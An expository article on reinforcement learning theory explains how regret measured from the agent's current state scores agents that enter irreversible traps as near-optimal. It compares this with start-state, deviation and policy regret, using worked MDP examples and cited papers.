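# Regret measured against what is still reachable, and why agents that enter traps score zero regret

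## Markov decision processes, gain and traps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by repeatedly taking an action, receiving a numerical reward and observing what has changed. Researchers commonly grade the agent by its regret, which is the reward that some benchmark would have earned minus the reward that the agent collected. Whether small regret indicates good performance depends on the benchmark. Many definitions use the best policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent that has entered a part of the environment it can never leave is then compared only with the best policy for that part, so its regret is almost certain to be small.

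### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones (Boone, 2024, *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes*).

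An MDP with two states, home (H) and the pit (P), is enough to show the problem with regret. At home the agent has two actions. "Work" gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves it in H. "Jump" takes it to P, where every action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to P. The jump itself gives a reward of 0 in one version, the plain jump, and 1 in the other, the rewarded jump. Because 1 is more than the reward for a step of work, an agent that looks only one step ahead will take the rewarded jump. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses nearly the same environment, with a reward of 1 at home.

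A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy, depends only on the current state, such as "in H, work". A policy may also depend on the whole history. A learning agent is a policy of this wider kind, since what it does in H on step 500 depends on what happened to it before. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, recall the classical result that in a finite MDP some deterministic stationary policy achieves a long-run average reward at least as high as any history-dependent policy can. Memory therefore gives no long-run advantage when the MDP is known, though it helps an agent find out which MDP it is in.

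### Discounted value and gain

To rank policies, we need to turn each one's endless stream of rewards into a single number. Adding up the rewards does not work, because an agent that earns 0.6 per step forever and one that earns 0.1 per step forever both collect an infinite total. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, compare the two usual alternatives.

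One is to discount. Pick a number γ (gamma) from 0 up to but not including 1, and count a reward that lies k steps ahead at γ to the power k times its face value. The discounted value of a state is the best expected sum on those terms:

V*(s) = the maximum over policies of E(r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …), starting from s.

Here r_t is the reward at step t and E is the expected value. Discounting can be read as a preference for earlier rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher give another reading that is often easier to think with: after every step the process stops with probability 1 − γ, for reasons outside the agent's control, and V*(s) is the undiscounted total reward the agent can expect before then. With γ = 0.99 the process lasts 100 steps on average, so working at home is worth 100 × 0.6 = 60. For general γ it is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). The pit is worth 0 for every γ.

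The discount factor γ determines whether a paid jump is a mistake. The jump is worth exactly 1, since nothing follows it, and working forever is worth more than 1 only if γ is above 0.4. A very short-sighted agent, with γ below 0.4, therefore has no reason by its own discounted valuation to stay out of the pit. The plain jump is worth 0 and is a mistake at every γ.

The alternative to discounting is to average. The gain of a policy π from state s is its long-run reward per step, and the optimal gain is the best that any policy achieves:

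g_π(s) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E(r_1 + … + r_T), starting from s;

g*(s) = the maximum of g_π(s) over policies.

So g*(H) = 0.6, from working forever, and g*(P) = 0. The paid jump changes neither value, because a single payment of 1, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. In general, one-off payments don't affect the gain. Boone gives an example in which two policies end up in the same state, earning 1 per step, but one collects 10 on the way and the other collects nothing. Their gains are equal, but they differ in bias, a second quantity that records such differences.

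For a fixed policy, the discounted value equals the gain divided by 1 − γ, plus the bias, plus an error that disappears as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the discounted value by 1 − γ therefore gives the gain in the limit. This is why theorists often work with (1 − γ)V*(s), which is on the scale of a single step's reward. For the home, it is 0.6 at γ = 0.99 and stays at 0.6 as γ rises.

### When the gain depends on where the agent is

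Both quantities are functions of the state s. Whether g*(s) varies with s depends on which states the agent can get back to, and theorists classify MDPs accordingly. Wan and colleagues credit the concept of a communicating MDP to Bather (1973) and of a weakly communicating MDP to Platzman (1977).

An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. It is weakly communicating if it has one closed set of mutually reachable states, which no policy can leave, and possibly other states that every policy eventually leaves for good. A multichain MDP, in the broad sense, may contain several separate closed sets, and an agent that enters one can never reach the others.

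Three states, A, B and C, are enough to illustrate each class. The agent receives a reward of 0.9 for staying in C, 0.5 for staying in B, 0.2 for staying in A (where that is possible), and 0 for moving between states.

| Class | What the agent can do | g*(A) | g*(B) | g*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Go round the ring A → B → C → A, or stay in any state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weakly communicating | From A, go to B (no staying); between B and C, move freely or stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
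| Multichain | From A, go to B or to C (no staying); B and C have no exit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the communicating ring, an agent that starts in A walks two steps to C and stays. After T steps it has collected 0.9(T − 2), an average of 0.9 − 1.8/T. This average is 0.8982 after 1,000 steps and approaches 0.9, the same limit as for an agent that starts in C. Boone's general proof uses the same strategy of going from any starting state to the part of the MDP with the highest long-run average and staying there. The trip takes a finite time on average, so the reward lost on the way, divided by T, shrinks to zero as T grows. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lasting advantage of one starting state over another is at most the optimal gain times the expected travel time between them. For A and C this bound is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which equals the reward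 the agent loses by starting in A.

In the weakly communicating sketch, the agent cannot return to A after leaving it. Leaving does not lower its long-run average reward, because every policy leaves A anyway and the agent can still reach the best state. Yu and Heidt (2026) note in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that in these two classes, once the agent has left any passing states, it can undo every mistake by steering back.

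In the multichain sketch the agent's only decision, at A, settles its income for ever. If it goes to B, no later cleverness will lift its average above 0.5. The optimal gain is now a function of the state, and Yu and Heidt set out the equation that it obeys:

g*(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · g*(s′), summed over next states s′.

The gain of a state is the highest expected gain of the next state that any one action can achieve, so an action can preserve the gain or lower it, but can't raise it in expectation. Luck can still raise it. If A had a single action that led to B or C on the toss of a coin, g*(A) would be 0.7, and half of all agents would end up at 0.9. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call the actions that lower the gain "gain-dropping". Going from A to B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, and jumping into the pit lowers it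 from 0.6 to 0. They also show that in a finite MDP, the expected number of such actions is finite under every policy. In the home and the pit it is at most one, so a single step does all the long-run damage, and afterwards all available actions are equally good as measured by gain.

Wan and colleagues describe a quick way to tell whether an MDP is communicating. An agent chooses at random, giving every action some probability in every state, and the MDP is communicating if the agent keeps revisiting every state. In the ring, the random agent keeps revisiting all three states. In the weakly communicating sketch it eventually leaves A for good, and in the multichain sketch it ends up in B or in C and stays there. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out that when moves involve no chance, the weakly communicating class can be tested on a drawing of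 the MDP. The MDP belongs to the class if, once the states that every policy abandons are erased, the arrows still connect each remaining state to every other.

Dewanto and Gallagher note that "multichain" also has a strict sense, in which at least one policy splits the MDP into two or more separate regions. The ring is multichain in that sense, because an agent that always stays put never leaves its starting state. But the agent could leave by changing its policy, so its gain is not at risk. Only the broad sense, which includes MDPs where no policy leads back, matters for irreversible mistakes. A constant gain also does not prove that an MDP is weakly communicating. If the agent could stay in A in the weakly communicating sketch, some policies would never leave A, which would break the definition, though g* would still be 0.9 everywhere.

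### Traps

A trap is a set of states that no policy can leave and whose gain is lower than the gain available before entry. The pit is a trap, and so is B in the multichain sketch for an agent that comes from A. C is also inescapable, but it is not a trap, because its gain is no lower than the gain available from A. Communicating and weakly communicating MDPs cannot contain traps, because their gain is the same in every state.

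*TW-CRL* (2025) uses a slightly different definition, based only on where a state leads. A trap state is any non-goal state from which every action leads to a trap state. The paper's example is a robot that pushes an object off the table and can no longer finish its task. The environment may give no negative reward when this happens, so the reward signal may not reveal the mistake. The rewarded jump is worse, because the reward encourages the agent to make it.

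Yu and Heidt regard this kind of irreversibility as pervasive in practice. A robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back, and a risky route may permanently damage its parts. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, observe that designers often list states that can never occur in play, such as a wall in the video game Breakout with a hole in the middle and every other brick in place. Such states also make the MDP formally multichain, but they are harmless because the agent never reaches them.

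Kosoy informally defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. This definition is the most revealing here because it depends on a benchmark that keeps earning reward at the old rate after the agent enters the trap.

### Regret and its benchmark

Regret always has the same form:

regret = benchmark − reward collected.

The benchmark is normally the reward a well-informed rival would earn, which Boone describes as an all-knowing planner with unlimited computing power. The rival knows the true MDP from the start, but the agent has to discover it, so some regret is unavoidable and theorists ask how fast it grows. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T (if it is "sublinear"), regret divided by T shrinks to zero and the agent's average reward catches up with the benchmark's. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps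 falling short by a fixed amount per step.

In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same for every state, and Bartlett and Tewari use T times that gain as the benchmark. They restrict themselves to this class because in a general MDP the agent might start in a state from which it cannot reach the best states, and then no guarantee is possible "unless we modify our criterion". In a multichain MDP, the optimal gain can differ between states, so the benchmark depends on which state we choose. One candidate is the gain of the first state, g*(s_1), which Fruit and colleagues use under the assumption that the agent can always get back to s_1 from any state it can reach. The other is the gain of the agent's current state. The two are equal until the agent takes an action that changes the gain.

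They differ in the example of the home and the pit. Suppose the agent runs for 1,000 steps, working for the first ten, jumping at step 11, and staying in P from step 12 to the end. The ten steps of work yield a total reward of 6. The jump adds nothing if it is plain and 1 if it is paid, and the remaining 989 steps add nothing, so the agent finishes with 6 or 7. Its regret depends on whether the benchmark after step 11 is the reward available from home or the reward available from P.

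## How regret measured from the current state prices a trap

Write s_t for the agent's state at step t and r_t for the reward it collects there. The two candidate benchmarks then give two formulas for regret over T steps:

start-state regret = T·g*(s_1) − (r_1 + … + r_T);

current-state regret = the sum, over t from 1 to T, of g*(s_t) − r_t.

In a communicating MDP the two are equal, because the gain is the same in every state. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) uses the first formula. The proofs use the two interchangeably. For example, a derivation in Boone's 2024 thesis begins by replacing T·g*(s_1) with the sum of the g*(s_t). This is valid when the gain is constant, but it changes the answer if the MDP contains a trap.

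### One jump, two totals

For the agent that jumps into the pit at step 11 of 1,000, regret builds up as follows.

| | Steps 1–10 | Step 11 (jump) | Steps 12–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-state regret, plain jump | 0 | 0.6 | 593.4 | 594 |
| Start-state regret, paid jump | 0 | −0.4 | 593.4 | 593 |
| Current-state regret, plain jump | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Current-state regret, paid jump | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

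The formulas give the same regret through the jump at step 11, because the agent is still at home when it makes that choice. From step 12 on, start-state regret grows by 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 at each step, while current-state regret grows by 0 − 0 = 0.

"Zero regret" here therefore means that average regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Entering the trap adds g*(s_t) − r_t, which is at most g*(s_t) if rewards are not negative. Each later step adds nothing, provided that the agent does as well as the trap allows. So the agent that takes the plain jump has a total regret of 0.6, or 0.0006 per step over 1,000 steps. Its start-state regret, by contrast, is 0.594 per step and approaches 0.6.

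Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, state the usual interpretation of regret figures, that an agent converges to optimal play if and only if its regret grows sublinearly. This is correct for communicating MDPs, the case they discuss. But when regret is measured from the current state and the agent falls into a pit, its regret is sublinear, because it stops growing after step 11, while its average reward goes to zero.

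Current-state regret also does not depend on when the agent jumps. If the agent took the plain jump at step 1, its start-state regret would be 600, compared with 60 if it waited until step 901. Its current-state regret would be 0.6 in both cases, which equals the start-state regret of jumping at step 1,000, when no later steps remain.

### The term that separates them

The gap between the two formulas follows from the definitions alone. Both subtract the same rewards, so these cancel:

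start-state regret − current-state regret = the sum, over t from 1 to T, of g*(s_1) − g*(s_t).

The quantity g*(s_1) − g*(s_t) is the gain that the agent has lost by step t. It is the total of all the changes along the way: g*(s_1) − g*(s_2), plus g*(s_2) − g*(s_3), and so on up to g*(s_{t−1}) − g*(s_t). A drop that happens between steps k and k + 1 appears in this total for t = k + 1, for t = k + 2 and for every later step up to T, which makes T − k appearances. Collecting them gives the identity

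start-state regret = current-state regret + the sum, over t, of (T − t) · (g*(s_t) − g*(s_{t+1})).

Current-state regret leaves out the last sum, in which each loss of gain is multiplied by the time that remains. In the example, gain drops once, from 0.6 to 0, between steps 11 and 12, when 989 steps remain. The missing term is 989 × 0.6 = 593.4. Adding it to 0.6 gives 594, and adding it to −0.4 gives 593, as in the table.

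An agent can also lose reachable gain in stages. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps, the best gain it can still reach falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after step 100 and from 0.5 to 0.2 after step 400. The missing term is 900 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.3 = 540. If the agent does its best at each level and loses one step's gain at each fall, its current-state regret is at most 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

An irreversible move does not by itself add to the missing term. The one-way move from A into C, for instance, leaves the two regrets equal. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which can't be undone but may well be what the drinker wants. It uses "irrecoverable" only for multichain MDPs whose components differ in optimal gain.

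Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, make a similar split for discounted rewards. They divide an agent's total shortfall at a given time into what it has already lost, what it is bound to lose because of the state it has reached ("state regret"), and what it will lose by continuing to act worse than it could ("residual regret"). Only the third is still under the agent's control.

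Their example is similar to the pit. The agent first picks one of two doors, A or B, for no reward, and it can never leave the room behind the door it picks. The better room gives a reward of 1 per step and the worse room at most 0.5. The agent starts out confident, wrongly, that door A is the better choice. Once inside, it tries one of two controls, and from the reward it learns everything about its environment, including that it should have picked door B, but it can no longer switch rooms. From then on it uses the best control in its room. Its residual regret is zero, while its state regret, added up without discounting, rises by 0.5 every period. In the terms used here, over 1,000 steps the missing term is 999 × 0.5 = 499.5. Current-state regret is 1 for the unrewarded step through the door, plus another 0.5 if the agent tries the wrong control first.

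*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) describes a third measure, the average loss, which lies between the two regrets. For each state the agent visits, the loss is the best possible reward over the next T steps minus what the agent goes on to earn in those steps, and these losses are averaged over all visits. In the plain-jump example, the 11 visits to the home each have a loss of between 594 and 600, because the jump is still ahead, and the 989 visits to the pit have none. The average is about 6.6. The mistake is counted, but the average is small because most visits are to the pit, and in a longer run it is even smaller relative to the reward at stake. For this reason, Auer and Ortner warn in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* that a small average loss doesn't guarantee a small total regret, because average loss refers to the states the agent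 actually visits, while total regret refers to the states an optimal policy would visit.

### When chance picks the next state

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every run, whether or not moves involve chance. With chance, though, a drop can be negative. In the earlier example, a coin toss sends the agent to B (gain 0.5) or C (gain 0.9), and g*(A) = 0.7. Over 1,000 steps, the missing term is 999 × (−0.2) = −199.8 for an agent that lands in C and +199.8 for one that lands in B. Current-state regret is 0.7 for both, because the move out of A earns no reward.

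Over many runs the luck cancels, and what remains can't be negative, because by the multichain optimality equation no action raises the gain in expectation. Whatever action a_t the agent picks,

the expected value of g*(s_{t+1}) = Σ p(s′ | s_t, a_t) · g*(s′) ≤ g*(s_t).

The expected drop is therefore at least zero at every step, even for an agent that remembers its whole history, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The weights T − t are never negative either, so the expected missing term is also at least zero. On average, then, start-state regret is at least as large as current-state regret. A guarantee that start-state regret stays small carries over to current-state regret, but the converse holds only if the missing term is small too.

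Zurek and Chen show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected number of gain-dropping actions is at most 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest expected loss that any such action causes. This holds because the agent has at most 1 unit of gain to lose and loses at least Δ in expectation each time. At home Δ is 0.6, so the bound is 1.67, and the true maximum is one jump. Since the losses are few, they mostly fall early in a long run, where the weight T − t is nearly T. For large T, the expected missing term divided by T therefore approaches the total gain the agent can expect to lose. In the example this limit is 0.6 per step, and the value has already reached 0.5934 at step 1,000.

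A multichain MDP has a second optimality equation, which compares only the actions that preserve the gain. Yu and Heidt note that when the gain is constant, the first equation holds trivially and only the second constrains the solution. Zurek and Chen describe the two parts of the task as a navigation problem, moving towards the best region, and a recurrent problem, doing well inside that region. They split the long-run shortfall of any fixed policy into two corresponding parts, and the navigation part is zero whenever the gain is the same everywhere. Current-state regret measures how well the agent solves the recurrent problem but omits its navigation errors.

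### A payment that makes the jump optimal

If entering a trap added only a little regret, an agent that minimised current-state regret would still have a slight reason to stay out. When the agent is at home and knows what the job pays, working forever gives zero regret and the plain jump gives 0.6. There are two ways to reverse this order.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of c for jumping into the trap. Current-state regret for the jump is then 0.6 − c, so jumping beats working once c exceeds 0.6. With c = 1, the jump's regret is −0.4. Start-state regret for a jump at step 11 of 1,000 is 594 − c, so by that measure jumping beats working only if c exceeds 594. The first threshold is the reward for one step of work, and the second is the reward for all the work the agent gives up.

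The reward for entering the trap can also be spread over many steps. Suppose the home also offers a dangerous job, which gives a reward of 0.65 per step and carries a 1% chance at each step of an accident that sends the agent to the pit. An agent that always takes this job lasts 100 steps on average. On each of those steps it earns 0.05 more than the gain of the home, which is still 0.6 because the safe job provides that forever. Its expected current-state regret is therefore about −5. Over 1,000 steps it collects about 65 units of reward while the safe worker collects 600, so its start-state regret is about 535. Current-state regret doesn't count any of its steps as a mistake, because the agent earns more than the benchmark until the accident and the same as the benchmark afterwards.

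Regret can be negative without anything having gone wrong. Even in communicating MDPs, a learner can collect slightly more than T·g*, for instance because it starts in a favourable state. Boone shows that the expected surplus is at most the span of the optimal bias, which is the difference between the bias's highest and lowest values across states.

A similar limit holds for current-state regret when there are traps. Zurek and Chen recall that one can always assign to each state a number h(s) such that, for every action,

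r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) ≤ g*(s) + h(s).

Rearranging the inequality shows that the regret from one step is at least the expected value of h(s′) minus h(s). When we sum over the run, the intermediate values cancel, so the expected regret is at least the expected h of the final state minus the h of the first. It can't be lower than minus the span of h. For the paid jump, the inequality requires 1 + h(P) ≤ 0.6 + h(H), so the smallest possible span is 0.4. For the dangerous job, 0.65 + 0.99·h(H) + 0.01·h(P) ≤ 0.6 + h(H) requires a span of at least 5. Both agents reach this lower bound, with regrets of −0.4 and −5. The apparent gain from entering a trap never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the run, while the loss that the formula omits grows with T.

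### A trap that ends the cost of learning

The other way to make the jump optimal doesn't require a reward for jumping. It works because an agent gives up reward while it learns, and an agent in the pit has nothing left to learn.

Suppose the home offers two jobs, and each step of work gives a reward of 1 or 0. One job gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities or which job is better. The plain jump, worth nothing, is still available. The gain of the home is 0.6, from always doing the better job, so every step at the worse job adds 0.1 to the expected regret under either formula. An agent that stays has to try both jobs and keep returning to the one that looks worse, in case early bad luck misled it.

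Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 how much this must cost. In the form that Boone's thesis gives for yes-or-no payoffs, expected regret divided by ln T is, in the limit, at least the sum over the worse options of

(the shortfall of the option) / kl(its rate, the best rate),

where kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one payoff gives on average that the true rate is p and not q. Here kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, and 0.1/0.0204 is about 4.9. The cost of learning is at least about 4.9·ln T.

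Roughly, the bound arises because the agent doesn't know whether the worse job pays slightly more than 0.6. To rule this out with a risk of error that shrinks like 1/T, the agent needs about ln T units of evidence. Each try at the worse job provides 0.0204 units, so the agent needs about 49·ln T tries, each of which adds 0.1 to its regret.

The theorem applies to a single state to which every action returns, which describes the home for as long as the agent doesn't jump. Both rates must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem describes only the limit as T grows, so one can't plug in T = 1,000 and read off a minimum of 34. The learner must also be consistent, meaning that for every possible pair of rates and every power η above zero, its regret grows more slowly than T to the power η. An agent that knows the two rates are 0.6 and 0.5, but not which job has which, falls outside the theorem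 if it is built only for those two cases. It can learn which job is better by working only at the better one and checking whether that job pays 60% or 50% of the time.

The agent that jumps at step 1 has a current-state regret of 0.6 for every T. Since 4.9·ln T grows without limit, any consistent learner that stays at home will eventually have higher regret. In practice this happens soon, because six tries at the worse job already add 0.6 of regret, as much as the jump. After six tries at each job, there is still a 47% chance that the worse one has paid at least as often as the better one, so an agent needs well over six tries at the worse job to learn reliably which is better.

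Over 1,000 steps, three simple rules compare as follows. The first needs knowledge that the agent lacks and is there for reference.

| Rule | Expected reward | Start-state regret | Current-state regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the better job | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Always do the worse job | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Jump at step 1 | 0 | 600 | 0.6 |

An agent that never learns and spends its whole life in the wrong job collects 500 units of reward, yet its current-state regret is more than 160 times that of the agent that collects nothing.

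Requiring consistency doesn't help. Boone and Maillard explain that the search for the smallest possible regret is only interesting among consistent learners. Otherwise a rule such as "always take the first job" would win, with zero regret whenever the first job is better and regret proportional to T whenever it isn't. Consistency excludes such rules, which do well in one environment but badly in others. But it doesn't exclude the rule "jump at step 1" when regret is measured from the current state. That regret equals the pay rate of the better job, which is below 1 for every pair of rates, so the rule is consistent in every environment of the family. Under start-state regret the rule is not consistent, because its regret is proportional to T in all of them.

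Traps that leave the agent something to learn produce more current-state regret than the pit. Suppose the agent can also enter a second trap, Q, at step 1 for no reward, and Q contains two jobs with unknown rates of 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that enters Q and learns consistently eventually earns close to 0.5 per step. The same lower bound applies inside Q, so the agent's regret there is at least about 5·ln T, in addition to the 0.6 for entering. In a long enough run, the agent in the pit therefore has lower current-state regret, although the agent in Q earns about half a unit more at almost every step.

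## Why a benchmark fixed at the start cannot be met, and the case for moving it

Start-state regret ranks the agents in these examples correctly. But when an agent doesn't know where its actions lead, no algorithm can keep start-state regret small in every environment the agent might face.

### Two doors

The standard example comes from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007). At its first step, an agent must go through one of two doors, and it can never come back. One door gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the first, and the other gives 0 at every step. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other. The agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds before it chooses.

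Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the regrets. Going left costs nothing in the first world and T in the second, and going right does the reverse. Choosing at random doesn't help. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. It has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both worlds, and its expected start-state regret is

(1 − p)·T if the good door is on the left;

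p·T if the good door is on the right.

The two regrets add up to T whatever p is, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm has a better worst case. If only one of n doors is good, the regrets over the n possible worlds add up to (n − 1)·T, so the worst is at least (1 − 1/n)·T, which is 0.9·T for ten doors.

When an agent is learning which of two jobs pays better, its regret grows only like ln T, because it can go back to the other job after trying the worse one. Here the agent can choose only once, so it can't use what it learns from the choice.

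A similar result holds in online learning, where an adversary sets the player's losses round by round and may react to earlier moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, take any algorithm and pick an action y that it plays in the first round with probability p above zero. Their adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the first action was y and to 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is about p·T, while a player who always chose some other action would lose nothing. They call this shortfall "policy regret". The usual measure, external regret, compares the algorithm with a player who chooses different actions but faces the losses the adversary set in response to the algorithm's moves. By that measure the regret is zero, because every action has the same loss from the second round on.

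Both arguments depend on the agent getting only one start. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* suggests measuring regret over many starts, as if several agents acted in copies of the same environment. If agents chose between the two doors one after another and shared what they found, only the first could choose wrongly. The total regret of 100 such agents would be at most T, or an average of 0.01·T each.

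### What a safe action changes

In the home-and-pit example, an agent that knows working will keep it at home can have zero start-state regret by working, so a trap doesn't by itself put the fixed benchmark out of reach. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* attributes the failure of sublinear regret to the presence of states with lower optimal gain. That is right for an algorithm that must handle every such MDP without help, but the pit also has a lower optimal gain, and an agent that knows about it can avoid it.

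However, a safe action isn't always enough. Suppose the agent knows that work is safe and gives a reward of 0.6 per step, but the jump leads either to the pit or to a palace that gives 1 per step forever. The two worlds look the same until the agent jumps. Let f be the fraction of the run that it expects to spend after the jump. Ignoring the jump itself, its regret is 0.6·f·T if the jump leads to the pit and 0.4·(1 − f)·T if it leads to the palace. Both are 0.24·T at f = 0.4, and any other f makes one of them larger. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the general dilemma that an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

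Still, the worker who never jumps is guaranteed 0.6 per step in both worlds, whereas the agent at the two doors has no guaranteed reward.

These results limit what an algorithm can guarantee, but they don't change how bad a trap is. An agent that picks the wrong door collects 0 instead of the T it would have collected behind the right one. It loses T even though no algorithm could have known which door was which.

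### Arguments for a benchmark that moves

Hutter's response to the two doors was to change the comparison. His subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. At each step he compares AIXI's action with the action a fully informed agent would take after the history AIXI itself has produced. The wrong door then counts as one wrong decision rather than T lost rewards. Hutter calls this "fairer", because one shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single decision made with too little information. He would call the agent asymptotically optimal if the proportion of wrong decisions went to zero.

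An agent behind the wrong door can't earn 1 per step whatever it does, so a benchmark of 1 is unfair to it and gives no guidance on how to act there. A benchmark based on what the agent can still earn distinguishes good from bad behaviour even there. Kearns and Singh gave a related reason for using such a benchmark in discounted learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, accept that nobody can guarantee bounded regret across environments with many different traps, but hold that one can still require a learner to make the best of whatever situation it is in.

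Moving the benchmark also permits much more general theorems. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in every computable environment, the value of their agent's policy approaches the best value still achievable given its history, so long as the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted. They don't assume that the environment has finitely many states or that the agent can ever return to a previous state. No theorem this general can hold for start-state regret, because the two-door environment is computable.

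One could instead lower the benchmark and keep it fixed. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) defines a worst-case optimal value for environments where mistakes can be irreversible. This value is the best average reward still available after the worst possible history. In the three-state multichain example, where A leads to B or C, it is 0.5. In the home and pit example it is 0, so every agent meets it, including one that stays at home and never works. Current-state regret is stricter because it keeps the benchmark at 0.6 until the agent jumps.

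### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make the broadest case for judging an agent from its current situation. They consider agents that never stop learning, in a world too complex for them to model fully. Such an agent never returns to an earlier state, just as a reader can't return to the state before reading their words. It therefore can't estimate what a different policy would have earned from the beginning. Because of this, they treat the future after each history as a new "world", and ask how well the agent adapts to the worlds it actually encounters.

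Their measure uses deviations, which are systematic changes to the policies the agent chooses, such as "always work instead". For a given deviation,

deviation regret = (1/T) · the sum, over t from 1 to T, of (return from step t with the deviation − return from step t without it).

Both returns start from the agent's actual history at step t and count discounted rewards over a window long enough that later rewards hardly matter. An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation goes to zero.

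With γ = 0.99 and the deviation "always work", the measure gives the plain jump a total of about 628, which is 0.63 per step over 1,000 steps and 0.0006 per step over a million. An agent about to jump at step 11 has a return of 0 and would have 60 if it always worked, so that step adds 60. Steps 1 to 10 add between 54 and 59 each, because the jump is still to come. From step 12 on, working is impossible and both returns are 0, so those steps add nothing.

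| Time of the plain jump | Reward over 1,000 steps | Deviation regret |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Step 11 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Step 901 | 540 | 6.0 |
| Never | 600 | 0 |

Deviation regret therefore counts the mistake. When the agent jumps, it adds the full discounted value of the work, 60, where current-state regret adds 0.6. But the agent jumps only once, and its regret is averaged over every world it reaches, nearly all of which are the pit. An agent that works for 900 steps before jumping scores 100 times worse than one that jumps immediately, because it has spent longer in worlds where it could have done better.

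Bowling and Elelimy call a version of this objection "fair". Two agents usually pass through different worlds, so comparing their deviation regrets doesn't show which agent is preferable. They recommend deviation regret for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, but say researchers may still need to compare expected discounted reward to rank agents.

An agent that chooses randomly enough can estimate what a deviation would have earned by giving extra weight to the occasions when it happened to act as the deviation would. But if one of the deviations is "jump", keeping the variance of this estimate bounded requires the agent to jump with at least some fixed probability whenever it is at home. At 1% per step, the agent would last 100 steps on average.

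### A pit the agent knows about

Hutter defends the moving benchmark on the grounds that the agent at the two doors had no way to know which was better, so it seems harsh to hold the result against it for ever. But neither his count of wrong decisions nor current-state regret depends on what the agent knew. An agent that guesses wrong at the doors has a current-state regret of 1, for the single step at which the better door would have given a reward, while an agent that knows exactly where the plain jump leads and jumps anyway has a regret of only 0.6.

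If an agent can meet a criterion by walking into a known pit, the criterion no longer measures the choice that mattered, which was whether to enter. It measures only how well the agent acts afterwards, and in the pit every action is equally good. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, noting that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 from then on is asymptotically optimal. Plaut and colleagues go further, classing this kind of regret with periodic resets and communicating MDPs as ways of assuming that every error is recoverable. In their example, a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

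The moving benchmark can also reward bad behaviour. Arora and colleagues observe that an algorithm can reduce its external regret either by losing less or by making its competitors lose more. If some action always makes the adversary set the next loss to 1 for every action, an algorithm that keeps choosing that action will have bounded regret, but it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

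*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that some sequences of actions have sublinear external regret but linear policy regret, and that others have the reverse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's last move. Over 1,000 rounds, always cooperating earns 3,000 and always defecting earns 1,004. When only these two fixed rules are compared, the defector has zero external regret and a policy regret of 1,996. The cooperator has zero policy regret but an external regret of 2,000, because defecting would have earned 2 more in each round if the opponent had never reacted.

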